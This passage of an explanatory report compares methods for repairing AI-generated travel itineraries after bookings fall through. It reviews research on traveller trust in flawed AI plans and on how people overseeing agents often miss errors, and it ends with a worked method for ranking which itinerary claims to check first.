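A revision counted as valid only if the whole itinerary passed TREK's checks and avoided the unavailable items. For valid revisions, the researchers also measured the share of original arrangements that stayed the same, such as the flight on a route, the hotel in a city or the attractions on a day. The models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash.

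| Method | One loss: valid revisions | One loss: plan kept | Impossible trips recognised | Several losses: valid revisions | Several losses: plan kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning, Gemini | 96.0% | 65% | 100% | 93.0% | 57% |
| Replanning, DeepSeek | 90.1% | 65% | 68.0% | 85.5% | 57% |
| Replanning, Qwen | 88.5% | 65% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 57% |
| Repair | 95.7% | 93% | 100% | 89.0% | 87% |
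| Editing, Gemini | 83.7% | 93% | 100% | 67.0% | 86% |
| Editing, DeepSeek | 84.8% | 92% | 100% | 75.5% | 87% |
| Editing, Qwen | 73.3% | 92% | 48.0% | 67.0% | 86% |

After a single loss, repair succeeded about as often as the best replanning system. Repair and editing made about one change per trip, while replanning averaged 6.6. After several losses, replanning with Gemini fixed eight more trips than repair did. Repair failed on 22 trips, timing out after five minutes on 12 of them.

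Replanning discarded a third of the plan, but the solver had no instruction to keep the old arrangements. A version that penalised changes would probably keep more of them. The measure also counts every arrangement equally, although replacing a non-refundable hotel costs a traveller much more than swapping one museum for another.

### When a local fix breaks the whole plan

A replacement can fix one item in a travel plan but disrupt the rest of the trip. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a replacement flight that arrives too late for a planned visit.

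A tight budget causes the same problem even when the schedule still works. Suppose the friends' hotel cancels and the nearest replacement costs €40 more per night. The new hotel has a room on the right dates, but it adds €120 to a plan that already uses almost all of the €1,600 budget. If the assistant drops the opera to pay for the hotel, the plan no longer includes something the friends asked for.

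Such conflicts may explain why editing did badly when a trip lost a flight, a hotel and an attraction together. With Gemini, editing fixed 19 of 50 such trips, and replanning fixed 46 of the same 50. Editing had fixed 84% of trips in the test with single losses. If it had the same independent chance of fixing each of the three losses, it would have fixed about 29 of the 50 trips. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different itineraries.

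### The traveller as the last check

The traveller is often the last person who can stop a bad booking. Christensen, Hansen and Wilson (2025), in *Understanding the role and impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) hallucination*, surveyed 900 consumers and found that many chose AI itineraries full of errors over other sources of travel advice. These consumers trusted the AI to be more impartial and to tailor its advice to them.

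Knowing that a plan contains errors may not deter people from following it. Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez (2026), in *AI Hallucinations in Tourism*, showed 1,004 students in Spain ChatGPT's suggestions for three days in Barcelona. About half also read that a recommended restaurant didn't exist and that a suggested route was a bad idea. These students rated the advice as less accurate than the others did. The errors had no significant direct effect on their intention to follow the itinerary, but reduced it indirectly by lowering trust.

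In a second experiment, 241 students read about a friend's trip planned with ChatGPT. Their average intention to follow the advice was 3.3 out of 7 when the friend's trip had gone badly and 4.9 when it had gone well. Real travellers usually learn the outcome too late for it to help. An earlier paper, *When ChatGPT Gives Incorrect Answers* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024), found a clearer effect of the errors themselves. In six experiments, people had stronger intentions to visit a place when the answers contained no incorrect information.

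People also struggle to find errors when they have the chance to correct them. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, in six everyday tasks. Three of the tasks came with flawed plans, and 79% to 97% of the people who couldn't edit these plans trusted them.

In a task about a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The outcome was correct for 6% of people when the agent worked alone and for 23% when they could approve or correct each step. Letting people edit plans sometimes made results worse. In a task about setting alarms, where the original plan was correct, allowing edits lowered the success rate from 95% to 75%.

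Explanations help people judge plans less than they seem to. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot moving balls between rooms. Participants judged 76% of the language model's plans correctly without an explanation and 88% with one. But the explanation stated whether the plan was right, so participants still decided wrongly 12% of the time after seeing the answer. When they could ask for a revised plan instead, they judged 69% correctly, though the difference from 76% could be due to chance.

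Better displays haven't solved the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising a coding agent ran tests and inspected the results, but their checks couldn't have revealed the hidden defect. Similarly, a traveller can't confirm the departure times in an itinerary by rereading it without checking a timetable.

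Asking for approval more often can make each approval less useful. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic have identified approval fatigue as a central weakness, because people who see many requests start approving them without looking. An assistant should therefore save its requests for steps that are expensive or impossible to undo, and show the details that matter, such as the city, date and cancellation terms.

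### Which claims to confirm first

The friends probably won't check all 40 critical claims, so they should start where a minute of checking prevents the largest expected loss. If a claim has probability p of being wrong, an undetected error would cost L, and checking takes c minutes, the expected saving per minute is

p × L / c.

This assumes that the check reliably finds the error and that the friends can still avoid the loss. The estimates below are invented.

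| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Loss if found too late | Minutes to check | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opera has two seats on Saturday | 20% | €300 (flights for the wrong weekend) | 2 | €30 |
| The last train leaves Melk when stated | 20% | €200 (a taxi or a night in Melk) | 2 | €20 |
| The hotel booking has the right city and dates | 1% | €450 | 1 | €4.50 |
| The friends meet the entry requirements | 0.5% | €1,600 | 5 | €1.60 |
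| A restaurant is open | 20% | €10 (a detour to another) | 5 | €0.40 |

The restaurant's hours are as likely to be wrong as the train time, but they come last because the friends can eat somewhere else. The figures don't have to be precise, because the restaurant would come first only if the estimated saving for the train were at least 50 times too high.

Evidence on common errors can help with the first column. In a survey by the tour company Civitatis, reported in TravelMole's *study some ai users doubt credibility of travel advice*, travellers mentioned mistakes such as outdated schedules, wrong prices and closed attractions listed as open. Rejón-Guardia and colleagues recommend extra checks for new restaurants, places whose hours change often, and transport prone to strikes.

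The friends should confirm each claim before making any non-refundable payment that depends on it. They could reserve a refundable hotel room first, then check that opera seats and flights are still available and buy both in one sitting. They should check the train time again the day before they go to Melk, because the timetable can change after they book.
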